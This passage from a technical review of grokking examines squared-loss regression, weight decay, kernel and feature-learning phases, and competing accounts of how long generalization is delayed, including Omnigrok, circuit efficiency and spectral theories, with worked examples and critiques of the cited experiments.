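Unlike cross-entropy, the squared loss $(f(\theta;x)-y)^2$ can reach zero. When the outputs equal the targets, its gradient is also zero, so training stops at the first fit it reaches unless something else moves the weights. Networks trained with squared loss also grok, so a growing margin cannot be the whole explanation.

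Weight decay can keep the weights moving after the training loss reaches zero. Suppose $f = uv$ has to output 1, and training starts at $u = 10$ and $v = 0.1$, where the loss is already zero. Gradient descent without weight decay never leaves this point. Weight decay shrinks both weights, so the output falls slightly below 1 and the loss gradient pushes it back up. The output stays within $\lambda/2$ of 1, while $u^2 - v^2$ shrinks like $e^{-2\lambda t}$. By $t \approx 3.5/\lambda$, the weights are close to $(1, 1)$ and their squared norm has fallen from 100 to 2, while the training loss has stayed practically zero.

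### The smallest norm that fits the data

Lyu and colleagues prove that regression has the same switch as classification, at the same time, $\frac1\lambda\log\alpha$. They again assume a smooth homogeneous network with zero output at the start, and they assume that the NTK features of the training examples are linearly independent. At time $\frac{1-c}{\lambda}\log\alpha$, for any $c$ between 0 and 1, the network's output on every input converges, as $\alpha$ grows, to $\langle\nabla f(\bar\theta;x), h^*\rangle$. Here $h^*$ is the shortest vector that satisfies

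$$\langle \nabla f(\bar\theta;x_i), h\rangle = y_i \quad\text{for every training example } i.$$

This is kernel regression with the initial NTK. The classification theorem requires dividing the output by a growing factor, but here the targets fix the output's scale.

By time $\frac{1+c}{\lambda}\log\alpha$, the weights come close to a KKT point of a different problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\theta;x_i) = y_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

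The margin problem requires each example's margin to be at least 1, while the regression problem requires each example to be fit with equality. Every example in regression can therefore contribute to the weights, with a positive or negative multiplier, whereas in the margin problem only those with the smallest margin can. The weights also stay bounded as $\lambda$ goes to zero, unlike in classification.

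The two problems are closely related when regression is used for classification. Suppose the target is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others. A network that fits these targets exactly has a margin of 1 on every training example, so its normalized margin is $1/\|\theta\|^L$. Among exact fits, the one with the smallest norm therefore has the largest normalized margin.

Regression and margin maximization are even more closely related on the full addition table. If we subtract $1/p$ from every target, so that the targets for each pair sum to zero, a rescaled version of the cosine network that Morwani and colleagues constructed fits them exactly. Every exact fit has margin 1, so none can have a smaller $L_{2,3}$ norm than this maximum-margin network. The minimum-norm exact fits are therefore also maximum-margin networks, and each of their neurons must have a single frequency. Like the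 Fourier theorem, this argument requires all $p^2$ pairs and the $L_{2,3}$ norm.

### Completing a multiplication table

Lyu and colleagues tested the regression theorems on a task with real-valued targets. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of a $97\times97$ table is $ij/97^2$, with $i$ and $j$ from 0 to 96. The model sees a random 5% of the entries, about 470, and has to fill in the rest. It computes the whole table as

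$$W = UU^\top - VV^\top,$$

where $U$ and $V$ are $97\times97$ matrices of weights that both start at $\alpha$ times the identity matrix. This model is homogeneous of degree 2, and its initial output is zero.

At the start, the gradient of entry $W_{ij}$ involves only the weights at positions $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$. The kernel between two different entries is therefore zero unless they mirror each other across the diagonal. For example, raising entry $(3,5)$ also raises $(5,3)$ but changes no other entry. In the kernel phase, the model fits every observed entry, copies it to the mirrored position, and leaves zeros everywhere else.

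The late solution follows from the calculation for the diagonal linear network, which carries over with the eigenvalues $w_k$ of $W$ in place of the coefficients. With $s = \alpha e^{-\lambda t}$, the squared norm of the weights is

$$\|U\|^2 + \|V\|^2 = \sum_k\sqrt{w_k^2 + 4s^4}.$$

As before, the penalty changes from a sum of squares to a sum of absolute values as $s$ shrinks. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries of $W$, so at first the penalty is smallest when the missing entries are zero. The later penalty, the sum of the absolute eigenvalues (the nuclear norm), favours matrices with few nonzero eigenvalues.

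For example, suppose three entries of a $2\times2$ table are 1 and the fourth, on the diagonal, is an unknown $x$. The sum of squares is $3 + x^2$, which is smallest at $x = 0$. The nuclear norm is $\sqrt{(x-1)^2+4}$ for $x$ up to 1 and $1+x$ beyond that, so it is smallest at $x = 1$. The second row then equals the first, so the matrix has rank 1, meaning it has a single nonzero eigenvalue. The multiplication table also has rank 1, because each entry is the product of its row and column numbers.

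The experiment used $\alpha = 10$, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of $10^{-4}$. The training loss reached its minimum after about 10 steps. This is consistent with the initial kernel, under which one step removes about 17% of the error on a typical observed entry. The test loss dropped sharply only after about $10^6$ steps.

The formula for the switch gives

$$\frac{\log\alpha}{\eta\lambda} = \frac{2.303}{0.1\times10^{-4}} \approx 230{,}000 \text{ steps},$$

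roughly a quarter of the observed wait. This does not contradict the theorem, which holds in the limit of large $\alpha$. In that limit, an extra wait of a few multiples of $1/\lambda$ is negligible compared with $\frac1\lambda\log\alpha$. Here $\log\alpha$ is only 2.3, and the extra wait is about $7.7/\lambda$. If the extra wait stayed that long for larger $\alpha$, it would fall below 10% of the predicted time only for $\alpha$ above $10^{33}$.

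Some extra delay is expected because $s$ is 1 at 230,000 steps, and the penalty is still almost quadratic for eigenvalues well below 2. Removing small eigenvalues requires a much smaller $s$, and each tenfold reduction of $s^2$ takes another 115,000 steps.

Lyu and colleagues also prove that, for this model, gradient flow eventually converges to a global minimum of the penalized loss, not just a KKT point, and approximately recovers a low-rank table. This requires a little random noise in the starting weights, which prevents training from getting stuck at saddle points. The theorem gives no time bound, so it does not show that recovery happens near $\frac1\lambda\log\alpha$. It also requires on the order of $\mu^4 d\log^2 d$ observed entries for a $d\times d$ table, where $\mu$ measures how unevenly the table's weight is spread over its rows. For the multiplication table, $\mu$ is about 3,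 so even with a constant of 1 the theorem requires about 160,000 entries, far more than the table's 9,409. The evidence for recovery from 470 entries is therefore experimental.

### Squared loss without any penalty

Gromov trained the quadratic network on modular addition with squared loss, full-batch gradient descent and no regularization. With 49% of the pairs used for training, test accuracy still rose suddenly, long after training accuracy had reached 100%.

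Training could continue after accuracy reached 100% because accuracy requires only that the correct answer have the highest score, while the squared loss stays above zero until every score matches its target. In this run, the training loss kept falling slowly after the network had all the training answers right. The test loss peaked just before test accuracy jumped, and the weight norms began to grow at about the same time. A shrinking norm therefore cannot have caused the jump, as Kumar and colleagues also found on addition mod 23.

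Gromov argues that at some point the network can lower the training loss further only by learning the right features. In some of his runs, however, the network levelled off at a memorizing solution and never generalized. This is expected without weight decay, because at zero training loss the gradient is also zero, so the features stop changing even if they are poor.

After grokking, the weights were periodic. Gromov measured how concentrated each neuron's Fourier transform was on a few frequencies. In a run with AdamW, this concentration rose from the start of training, rose faster around grokking, and kept rising after test accuracy reached 100%. It levelled off below the value for exact cosines.

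Gromov claims that gradient descent approximately finds the specific weights he wrote down. His evidence is that the phases of the trained neurons nearly satisfy the rule $\theta_u+\theta_v=\theta_w$, more closely with AdamW than with gradient descent. Mohamadi and colleagues, who use the same architecture, write in a footnote that this did not seem to be the case in their experience, but they give no measurements there.

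Gromov's results support a weaker claim than his wording suggests. Training seems to find weights from the same family as his formula, but with better phases. In the formula, the two input phases are independent and random. In the trained networks they are not independent, and those networks reach perfect accuracy at a smaller width than networks built from the formula.

### Linear models that generalize late

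Gromov links grokking to feature learning and writes that models with fixed random features do not grok modular functions. But on other tasks, even a linear model can generalize long after it has fitted its training data.

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained one linear model, the student, to copy another, the teacher, on random Gaussian inputs. Let $D$ be the difference between their weights. With squared loss, learning rate $\eta$ and no weight decay, it evolves as

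$$D(t) = e^{-2\eta\Sigma t}D(0),$$

where $t$ counts steps and $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the training inputs. Along an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with eigenvalue $\nu$, the error shrinks at rate $2\eta\nu$. Averaging over the eigenvalues gives

$$\mathcal L_{\text{train}} \approx \mathbb E_\nu\big[\nu\,e^{-4\eta\nu t}\big], \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{test}} \approx \mathbb E_\nu\big[e^{-4\eta\nu t}\big].$$

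If the training inputs hardly vary along some direction, its $\nu$ is small and the error in that direction shrinks slowly. Because of the extra factor $\nu$, this error also contributes little to the training loss, but it counts fully in the test loss.

Let $r$ be the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. For large samples with $r$ below 1, the smallest eigenvalue of the empirical input covariance is about $(1-\sqrt r)^2$. With 1,000 dimensions and about 1,110 examples, $r$ is 0.9 and this eigenvalue is 0.0026. Late in training, the training and test losses fall at the same exponential rate, and the test loss is about 1/0.0026, or 380, times the training loss.

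Levi and colleagues turn this into grokking by counting a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a threshold, such as 0.001. Accuracy then reaches 95% when the loss falls to a quarter of the threshold. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $r = 0.9$, their late-time formulas predict that training accuracy reaches 95% after about 2,400 steps and test accuracy after about 23,000. With 10,000 examples, the gap is at most a few dozen steps. The test loss passes the threshold smoothly, and they conclude that the jump is an artifact of the accuracy measure and that the model does not go from memorizing to understanding.

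This conclusion applies to regression tasks with a threshold added afterwards, but not to modular addition with cross-entropy, where the prediction is the class with the highest score and the features visibly change.

If there are more dimensions than examples, some eigenvalues are zero, and the data provide no gradient along the corresponding eigenvectors. Without weight decay, the test loss therefore stops falling at $1 - 1/r$ of its initial value, or one third for $r = 1.5$. Weight decay slowly removes the remaining error.

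Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, turned this last case into a proof. Their model is $f = \langle\theta,\phi(x)\rangle$, with a fixed list of $m$ features $\phi(x)$ and fewer than $m$ training examples. They train it by gradient descent with squared loss and weight decay, which is ridge regression, and they draw the starting weights at random with variance $\nu_0^2$. The delay arises in four steps:

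1. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is $\phi(x)$, which never changes. The kernel $\langle\phi(x),\phi(x')\rangle$ therefore stays the same throughout training.
2. The gradient of the loss is a combination of the training examples' feature vectors. It can change only the part of $\theta$ that lies in their span.
3. The rest of $\theta$ has no effect on the training outputs. Weight decay shrinks it by a factor $1-\eta\lambda$ per step, and nothing else acts on it.
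4. The features of a new input usually have a component outside the span. The random starting weights therefore add an error to each new prediction until weight decay has removed them.

For example, suppose the true weights are $(1, 0)$ and a model starts at $(0, 10)$. It trains on the input $(1, 0)$ with target 1, using weight decay $\lambda$. The first weight soon reaches 1, but the model then predicts about 11 for the input $(1, 1)$, where the correct answer is 1. This error takes about $4.6/\lambda$ units of time to fall below 0.1.

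Without weight decay, the model would settle at the fit closest to its starting weights, but a little weight decay makes it drift towards the fit closest to zero. Both solutions fit the data using the same features.

Xu and colleagues bound the last step $t_1$ at which the training loss is still above a chosen level, and the first step $t_2$ at which the test loss falls below one. For Gaussian features with variance $1/m$ and a level of 0.01 for both losses, the bounds are roughly

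$$t_1 \le \frac{n\,\ln(1400\,m\,\nu_0^2)}{2\eta\,\lambda_{\min}^+}, \qquad t_2 \ge \frac{\ln\!\big(12.5\,\nu_0^2\,(m-n)/m\big)}{2.02\,\eta\lambda},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}^+$ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$, whose factor $\Phi$ lists the training features. With their default values of 100 examples, 1,000 features, $\nu_0 = 1$, $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the training loss is low after at most about 1,500 steps, while the test loss stays high until at least step 12,000. Dividing $\lambda$ by 10 multiplies the second number by 10 and leaves the first unchanged. The measured times followed the same trends.

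However, these default values make the task easier than it sounds. The true weights have norm 1, so a model that always outputs zero has a test loss of 0.001, well below the level of 0.01. The drop in test loss in these runs therefore shows only that the effect of the random starting weights faded, not that the model learned the teacher. The theorem guarantees an arbitrarily small test loss, but the number of examples it requires grows with the inverse square of that loss.

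The bound on $t_2$ contains $\ln(\nu_0^2)/(2\eta\lambda)$, which equals $\ln(\nu_0)/(\eta\lambda)$. Apart from constants, this is the law $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha$ that Lyu and colleagues derived for the end of the kernel phase. A delay that scales with $1/\lambda$ and the logarithm of the starting scale is therefore not evidence of a switch to feature learning. The mechanisms still differ, because Lyu and colleagues assume zero output on every input at the start, which rules out leftover random predictions of this kind as the cause of their delay.

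### Noise in the labels

Random noise in the training labels can replace weight decay. Lyu and colleagues restate a 2022 result by Li and co-workers on the diagonal linear network, trained with squared loss on one random example at a time. Each step adds fresh Gaussian noise to the label. The inputs are Gaussian with $d$ coordinates, and the true rule depends on only $\kappa$ of them.

The theorem applies when the training set is larger than a constant times $\kappa\ln d$ but smaller than a fixed fraction of $d$. In this range, gradient flow alone reaches a solution with zero training loss but an expected test loss of at least a constant times the squared norm of the true coefficients. With label noise, the network leaves this solution only on a timescale of $\eta^{-2}$ steps, and its test loss then goes to zero.

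Noise repeatedly moves the weights off the set of zero-loss solutions, and the gradient moves them back. On average, the weights drift along this set towards lower sharpness, where the loss rises less steeply as the weights move away from a minimum. Each step moves the weights by an amount proportional to $\eta$, but the average drift per step is proportional to $\eta^2$, so the drift takes on the order of $\eta^{-2}$ steps, which is 10,000 for $\eta = 0.01$ and a million for $\eta = 0.001$.

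For this network, one can work out what flatness favours. At zero loss, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight is

$$\frac2n\sum_i\|\nabla f(\theta;x_i)\|^2 = \frac8n\sum_i\sum_k x_{i,k}^2\,(u_k^2+v_k^2).$$

With Gaussian inputs of variance 1 this is roughly $8\|\theta\|^2$, so flatter solutions have smaller weights. For given coefficients $w_k = u_k^2 - v_k^2$, the smallest possible squared norm is $\sum_k|w_k|$. The noise therefore favours the same sparse solutions as weight decay, though no term in the loss penalizes the norm. In other networks the flattest solution need not have the smallest norm.

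Xu and colleagues describe their ridge regression theorem as the first proof to cover all the stages of grokking. The label-noise theorem also covers an early fit, a prolonged failure on new data and eventual generalization, but only in the limit of small learning rates. The ridge result adds explicit bounds on when each stage happens.

### Kernel machines that update their features

The linear models show a delay without feature learning. Feature learning can also produce grokking without a neural network or gradient descent. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, trained kernel machines on modular arithmetic with an algorithm called Recursive Feature Machines. It starts from a fixed kernel such as $(x^\top M x')^2$, with $M$ equal to the identity matrix, and repeats two steps:

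1. Solve kernel regression exactly on the training pairs, which gives a predictor $f$ with zero training loss.
2. Replace $M$ by a power (here the square root) of the average of $\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^\top$ over the training inputs, where the gradient is with respect to the input.

The second step strengthens the input directions that affect the predictor most. When $M$ is the identity, the kernel treats all numbers alike, so the first predictor is a symmetric kernel method covered by the lower bound of Mohamadi and colleagues. The bound does not apply to later predictors because their kernels depend on the training data.

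For modulus 61, test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight iterations and then rose quickly to 100%. Training loss was zero in every iteration, so it could not predict the change. Test loss also stayed nearly constant at first, even when Mallinar and colleagues measured it only on the correct answer's score. The jump is therefore not a threshold artifact like the one in the linear student and teacher.

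The matrix $M$ changed gradually during the flat period. For addition and subtraction, its off-diagonal blocks became circulant (each row is the row above shifted by one place) or mirror images of circulant matrices. Each entry in such a block depends only on the difference or the sum of two numbers, mod $p$. The eigenvectors of circulant matrices are Fourier waves, and Mallinar and colleagues give theoretical evidence that kernel machines with these features add numbers by a Fourier method. For multiplication and division, the same pattern appeared after they reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition.

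They also tested the features separately by multiplying the inputs by random circulant matrices before training. Ordinary kernel machines then learned modular arithmetic easily, and neural networks needed much less training. This is strong evidence that the shift structure of the features, however it arises, is what matters for generalization on this task.

### The role left for the margin

In matrix completion, ridge regression and the label-noise example, many solutions fit the training data. Training reaches one of them quickly, and a much weaker influence then slowly moves the model to another. This part of the two-implicit-biases account doesn't need a margin. The influence can be a norm penalty or label noise, and it may or may not change the features. In the kernel machines, repeated feature updates play a similar role, although each update solves the regression from scratch.

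Delayed generalization in regression does not always involve moving from one exact fit of the training data to another. When a linear student has more training examples than input dimensions, only the teacher's weights fit the data exactly, and the delay comes from slow convergence to them. In Gromov's runs, the network got every training answer right before it had fitted the target scores, so the ordinary training loss could still drive generalization.

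The margin becomes essential when the loss has an exponential tail, because the examples with the smallest margins then come to dominate the gradient.

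## The length of the delay and the competing explanations

Most explanations of grokking give a similar formula for how long a network takes to generalize after fitting its training data: some number divided by $\eta\lambda$, the learning rate times the weight decay. They differ on what happens during the delay. In the margin account, the normalized margin grows as the network leaves the kernel regime. Other accounts focus on the size of the weights, competition between two parts of the network, or the small training error that weight decay leaves behind.

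### A zone of weight norms

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark explain the delay by the weight norm. They trained networks with the norm held at a chosen value and plotted the final losses against that value. Training loss was high for small norms and low for all larger ones, like the letter L. Test loss was low only in a band of intermediate norms, which they call the Goldilocks zone, and rose on both sides of it, like a U. A network that starts with large weights quickly finds a poor solution nearby, and weight decay then shrinks the weights into the zone. If decay alone acts, going from norm $w_0$ to the edge of the zone at $w_c$ takes

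$$t = \frac1\lambda\log\frac{w_0}{w_c}.$$

This explains why larger starting weights and weaker decay both lengthen the delay. Constraining the norm also nearly eliminated grokking on modular addition.

Lyu and colleagues' point that a homogeneous network can represent the same classifiers at every norm is an objection to this account. But limiting the norm does rule out some solutions if the training loss also has to be low. Suppose that in a network of degree 2 every training margin has to be at least 10. At a squared norm of 1,000, any weights with a normalized margin of at least 0.01 meet this requirement. At a squared norm of 100, the normalized margin has to be at least 0.1. Shrinking the weights while keeping the fit therefore removes the solutions with the smallest normalized margins first, so the upper edge of the zone can be expressed as a condition on margins.

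Solutions that generalize still exist above that edge. At a large fixed norm, the weights with the lowest cross-entropy loss have nearly the largest normalized margin. The high test loss there must come from where training stops or gets stuck, not from what the network can represent. This fits the finding in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* that networks held above the usual norm still generalize, but later.

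### Competing circuits

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) describe a network as a sum of circuits, each of which computes its own scores. A memorizing circuit stores the training pairs, and a generalizing circuit computes the rule. They assume the generalizing circuit is slower to learn but more efficient, meaning it produces larger scores for the same weight norm. The network therefore memorizes first, and weight decay later shifts the norm towards the generalizing circuit.

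For a homogeneous network, the circuit-efficiency account is largely the same as the margin account. If a circuit of degree $L$ has weights of norm $N$ and gives the correct answer a lead of at least $q$ on every training pair, a natural measure of its efficiency is $q/N^L$, which is its normalized margin. Once the network fits the data, the loss keeps the leads roughly constant while weight decay lowers the norm. Preferring the more efficient circuit then means minimizing the norm at a fixed margin, which is the maximum-margin problem. However, the circuit account compares only two candidate solutions rather than all of them, and it assumes that memorizing is faster, whereas the theory of the kernel phase derives an early fit from large initial weights.

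Varma and colleagues' most distinctive predictions concern the amount of data. Each additional pair makes memorizing more expensive, but the rule costs the same for any number of pairs. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which both circuits are equally efficient. The earlier comparison of the lookup table with the cosine network gives this size for quadratic networks under the $L_{2,3}$ norm:

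$$n_{\text{crit}} = \sqrt{2p}\,(p-1),$$

or about 1,340 pairs for $p = 97$.

Varma et al. predicted that a network that has already generalized should stop generalizing if it continues training on a subset smaller than the critical size, which they call ungrokking. In their experiments with transformers on modular addition, test accuracy fell after the switch to a smaller subset, and the final accuracy changed sharply near a critical size. As predicted, the strength of weight decay hardly affected the final accuracy. The margin account makes the same predictions. If the training set for $p = 97$ shrinks to 1,000 pairs, the lookup table's margin is 1.3 times the cosine network's, and the direction with the largest margin does not depend on $\lambda$ as long as $\lambda$ is small. Ungrokking differs from misgrokking, where test accuracy falls on a fixed dataset.

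Varma and colleagues also predicted semi-grokking, in which a network trained near the critical size generalizes late but only partly, and they observed it in some runs. The idealized networks do not explain why accuracy is partial. At the critical size, dividing the $L_{2,3}$ norm between the lookup table and the cosine network in any proportion gives the same training margin. But the lookup table adds zero to the scores of unseen pairs, so even a tiny cosine component would classify all of them correctly. Partial accuracy requires memorizing neurons that disturb the scores of unseen pairs. Trained networks likely have such neurons, but the comparison of margins does not include them.

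### Shrinking the weights without changing the fit

*The Geometry of Grokking*, by Musat and colleagues, describes the wait as a search among solutions that already have zero loss. Let $J$ be the matrix of gradients of the training outputs, and let $K = JJ^\top$ be the NTK on the training set. A small change $v$ of the weights leaves the training outputs unchanged if $Jv = 0$. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, and the loss cancels the part of that pull that would change the outputs. In the limit of small steps and weak decay, the remaining motion is

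$$\dot\theta = -\lambda\big(\theta - J^\top K^{-1}J\theta\big).$$

For a homogeneous network that fits the targets $y$ exactly, $J\theta = Ly$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\theta\|^2 = -2\lambda\big(\|\theta\|^2 - L^2\,y^\top K^{-1}y\big).$$

While the norm is large, it falls almost as fast as it would under weight decay alone. It stops falling when the two terms in the bracket are equal, which happens at a squared norm of 2 in the network $f = uv$ with target 1.

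Musat and colleagues derived an explicit formula for how the first layer of a two-layer network moves in this phase, using an approximation that separates that layer from the other weights. Simulations with the predicted gradients reproduced the delay and the learned features. But the result requires a set of zero-loss solutions, which cross-entropy does not have. With cross-entropy, the corresponding problem is to minimize the norm at a fixed margin, as in the theorem of Lyu and colleagues.

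### Training error that drives feature learning

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, start from the small training error that remains under squared loss because weight decay keeps lowering the outputs. Let $\Lambda_j$ be an eigenvalue of the NTK on the training set and $y_j$ the part of the targets along its eigenvector. If the kernel stays fixed, the error in that direction settles at

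$$\sigma_j = -\frac{L\lambda}{\Lambda_j + L\lambda}\,y_j ,$$

with $\lambda$ in units in which the data loss is half the sum of squared errors. For $L = 2$, a direction with $\Lambda_j = 100\lambda$ keeps 2% of its target as error, and one with $\Lambda_j = 2\lambda$ keeps half. The largest relative errors are therefore in the directions that the current features represent poorly.

When the eigenvalues are much larger than $\lambda$, this error produces exactly the force that keeps the outputs constant in Musat and colleagues' equation. Inserting $\sigma = -L\lambda K^{-1}y$ into gradient flow with weight decay gives the same motion along the zero-loss solutions. The two papers describe the same process, one in terms of the weights and the other in terms of the kernel.

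Pracher and colleagues then follow the kernel's strength $\Lambda$ in a single Fourier direction that the task needs. They assume that correcting the output in that direction also strengthens the kernel there, at a roughly constant rate $a > 0$. Once the error has settled, this gives

$$\dot\Lambda = 2\lambda\Big(\frac{ay}{\Lambda+2\lambda} - \Lambda\Big).$$

Every term on the right is proportional to $\lambda$ to leading order, because the error that drives the growth exists only through weight decay. For weak decay, $\Lambda^2$ approaches $ay$ exponentially at rate $4\lambda$. If the network generalizes when $\Lambda$ rises from $\Lambda_0$ to a threshold $\Lambda_g$, the number of steps is about

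$$\frac{1}{4\eta\lambda}\log\frac{ay-\Lambda_0^2}{ay-\Lambda_g^2}.$$

With stronger decay, $\Lambda$ levels off at a lower value. Above a critical $\lambda$, it never reaches the threshold, and as $\lambda$ approaches that value from below, the delay grows logarithmically.

To test this, they trained 7,560 ReLU networks on addition mod 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates $\eta$ and 90 decay strengths $\lambda$. Each network had 256 hidden units and trained on 368 of the 529 pairs for 24,000 steps. Across the networks that generalized, the step at which test accuracy first reached 10% was proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$. For weak decay, the boundary between memorizing and generalizing lay near $\eta\lambda = 1.1\times10^{-4}$. At that boundary, decay alone would shrink the weights to about 7% of their initial size over 24,000 steps. A grid of 1,890 transformers, which are not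 homogeneous, showed the same dependence on $\eta\lambda$.

The detailed curve for the boundary is weaker evidence. Pracher and colleagues inferred $\Lambda_0$, $\Lambda_g$ and $ay$ from the boundary itself rather than measuring them. The fitted threshold is only 0.03% above the starting strength, and the fit also needs a free factor that slows the dynamics about 25-fold. They acknowledge that the fitted values do not measure how much the kernel grows. The experiment therefore supports the dependence on $\eta\lambda$ much more strongly than it supports the proposed mechanism.

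An intervention gives better evidence for the mechanism. The experiment used 40 pairs of networks trained on addition mod 97, with the same starting weights and data within each pair. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its kernel, averaged over examples with the same answer, towards that of an already trained network. Average test accuracy reached 50% long after the penalty ended, at about 13,500 steps in the networks that had the penalty and 20,200 in the others. Forming task-aligned features early therefore shortens the delay. The penalty changes many Fourier directions at once, so the experiment does not test the equation for a single direction.

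### A threshold for the norm and a threshold for the angle

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, return to the weight norm, now for AdamW. (Their paper is separate from *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, whose first author is also called Truong.) Let $V = \|\theta\|^2$. If the gradient of the loss is negligible after memorization, each step multiplies $V$ by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$, so $\log V$ falls by about $2\eta\lambda$ per step. Under AdamW, the gradient steps remain large, and the measured rate was lower by a factor $\kappa$ of about 0.24 in one-layer transformers. If the network generalizes when $V$ reaches a threshold $V_\star$, the delay in steps is

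$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{2\kappa\,\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}.$$

With $\eta = 10^{-3}$ and $\lambda = 1$, each halving of $V$ takes about 1,400 steps.

After $\kappa$ and $V_\star$ were set using one combination of task and settings, they were used to predict the delay in 26 other runs with different learning rates and decay strengths. The average error was 17.7%, although the delays varied by a factor of 41. Runs that differed only in the random seed varied by about 20%, so a much smaller error would be hard to achieve. Adding other moduli and a fully connected network raised the average error to 23.3%, and the error for $p = 53$ was 67%.

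However, most of this success comes from $\eta\lambda$. Within an architecture, the ratio $V_\star/V_{\text{mem}}$ varied by only about 14%, so the logarithm accounts for little of the wide range of delays. In a simple regression, the delay was almost exactly inversely proportional to $\eta$. The norm ratio, which is specific to this explanation, had an exponent of $-0.91$ instead of the predicted $+1$ and explained only 8% of the variance.

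Truong and colleagues add a second condition because shrinking all the weights equally hardly changes the predicted answers. The weights also have to turn away from their direction at memorization by an angle $\alpha$. If an unseen pair needs its margin to rise by $M$, and turning the weights changes the margin by at most $G$ per unit of sideways movement, then

$$G\,\sqrt{V_{\text{mem}}}\,\sin\alpha \ \ge\ M .$$

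Choosing $M$ so that the network changes its answers on enough misclassified validation pairs gives a threshold angle. At $p = 97$, the estimates $M \approx 800$, $G \approx 10$ and $\sqrt{V_{\text{mem}}} \approx 109$ give a threshold of 47°, and the trained networks generalized at about 47.8°. A constant calibrated on $p = 89$ predicted the same angle to within 1.3%.

The formula is less secure than this agreement suggests. The paper's introduction states it with an extra factor of 2 in the denominator, which would give about 21° for the same estimates. The derivation also assumes that the features are already in place at memorization and hardly change during the turn, but kernel measurements by Mohamadi and colleagues and by Pracher and colleagues show substantial change after the network has fitted the data. The angle is most useful as an empirical marker of when the transition happens.

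At the moment of memorization, Truong and colleagues either froze the weight norm or switched off weight decay. None of these six runs generalized, and their weights turned by only about 12°, while all three control runs generalized. This shows that decay matters for generalizing within the length of the runs under AdamW, but not that generalization is impossible without it. The runs without decay could also have failed because of softmax collapse, which Prieto and colleagues found in such runs.

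Multiplying the weights by 0.9 at memorization tests the norm threshold more directly. With the fitted $\kappa$, the law predicts that this will shorten the delay by about 420 steps. In three pairs of runs, the delay increased by a median of 80 steps, with a 95% interval from a decrease of 353 to an increase of 419. These results do not support the law, but three pairs are too few to reject it.

### A margin made of Fourier modes

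Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, relates the delay to the number of frequencies available to the network. Let $\alpha_k$ be the amplitude of the cosine with frequency $k$ in the scores. At the answer next to the correct one, this cosine is lower by $\psi_k = 1-\cos(2\pi k/p)$ per unit of amplitude. He defines the test-relevant margin as

$$m = \sum_k \alpha_k\psi_k .$$

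The quantity $m$ differs from the training margin, which is already positive for every training pair after memorization. At that point $m$ is close to zero because the network has not yet organized its scores into cosines. It also compares the correct answer's score with that of only one neighbouring answer, while the usual margin compares it with the highest wrong score.

He assumes that the squared weight norm is about $\sum_k\alpha_k^2$. For a given $m$, the norm is then smallest when $\alpha_k$ is proportional to $\psi_k$, so every frequency is active. If $m$ is replaced by the lead over all wrong answers, equal amplitudes are best, as in the maximum-margin network for modular addition. For $p = 53$, equal amplitudes give a smallest lead of 5.2 per unit of norm, compared with 4.2 for amplitudes proportional to $\psi_k$.

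For the dynamics, Schiffman assumes that weight decay pulls $m$ down at rate $\lambda$ and that the corrections which preserve the fit push it up by an amount proportional to $\lambda\sum_k\psi_k^2$. That sum equals $\frac34 p$, so

$$\dot m = -\lambda m + \lambda\,c\,p, \qquad m(0)\approx 0,$$

for some constant $c$. If the network generalizes when $m$ reaches a fixed threshold, the delay is

$$\tau = -\Omega\,\log\Big(1-\frac{p_{\text{crit}}}{p}\Big), \qquad \Omega \propto \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}.$$

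A larger $p$ makes more frequencies available and shortens the delay, and below $p_{\text{crit}}$ the network never generalizes. The analysis assumes the push proportional to $\lambda$ rather than deriving it.

He trained two-layer transformers with AdamW on half of the pairs, using 12 seeds per setting. For $p = 53$, the delay scaled as $\lambda^{-0.95}$. For $p$ from 31 to 101, the formula fitted closely with $\Omega \approx 3{,}800$ and $p_{\text{crit}} \approx 21$, giving a delay that falls from about 4,300 to 890 steps. Networks with $p = 17$, 13 and 11 had not generalized after 50,000 steps. One-layer transformers gave similar results.

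A larger $p$ also brings more training pairs, so to separate the two effects he kept $p = 31$ and enlarged the dataset, either by training one network on several separate copies of the table or by giving each number several names. The delay stayed within about 35% of the value predicted for $p = 31$, while a prediction based on the number of examples was off by a factor of 2 to 4.

These controls do not rule out the critical dataset size of Varma and colleagues as an explanation. In the quadratic network, the critical share of the table is 39% at $p = 11$, 25% at $p = 31$ and 14% at $p = 101$. Because half of the table is always available for training, a larger $p$ puts the network further above the critical size. Both controls kept $p$ and the share of each table fixed, so they would not reveal this effect. An experiment that varies $p$ while keeping the training set at a fixed multiple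 of the critical size would reveal it.

Longer training gives some support for the preference for many frequencies. In three transformers with $p = 53$, the number of frequencies grew towards the maximum of 26 over 20,000 epochs, but it stayed small in copies trained without weight decay after generalization. This growth contrasts with the earlier evidence that transformers keep only a few frequencies, and the assumption about the norm may explain the difference. Under that assumption, a frequency of strength $s$ adds $s^2$ to the squared norm, so the norm is smaller when the same total strength is spread over more frequencies. In a network of degree 3, the norm is smaller when the strength is concentrated.

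### Why the timing does not settle the question

The three laws multiply the same factor, $1/(\eta\lambda)$, by a different logarithm.

| Source | Quantity that crosses a threshold | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
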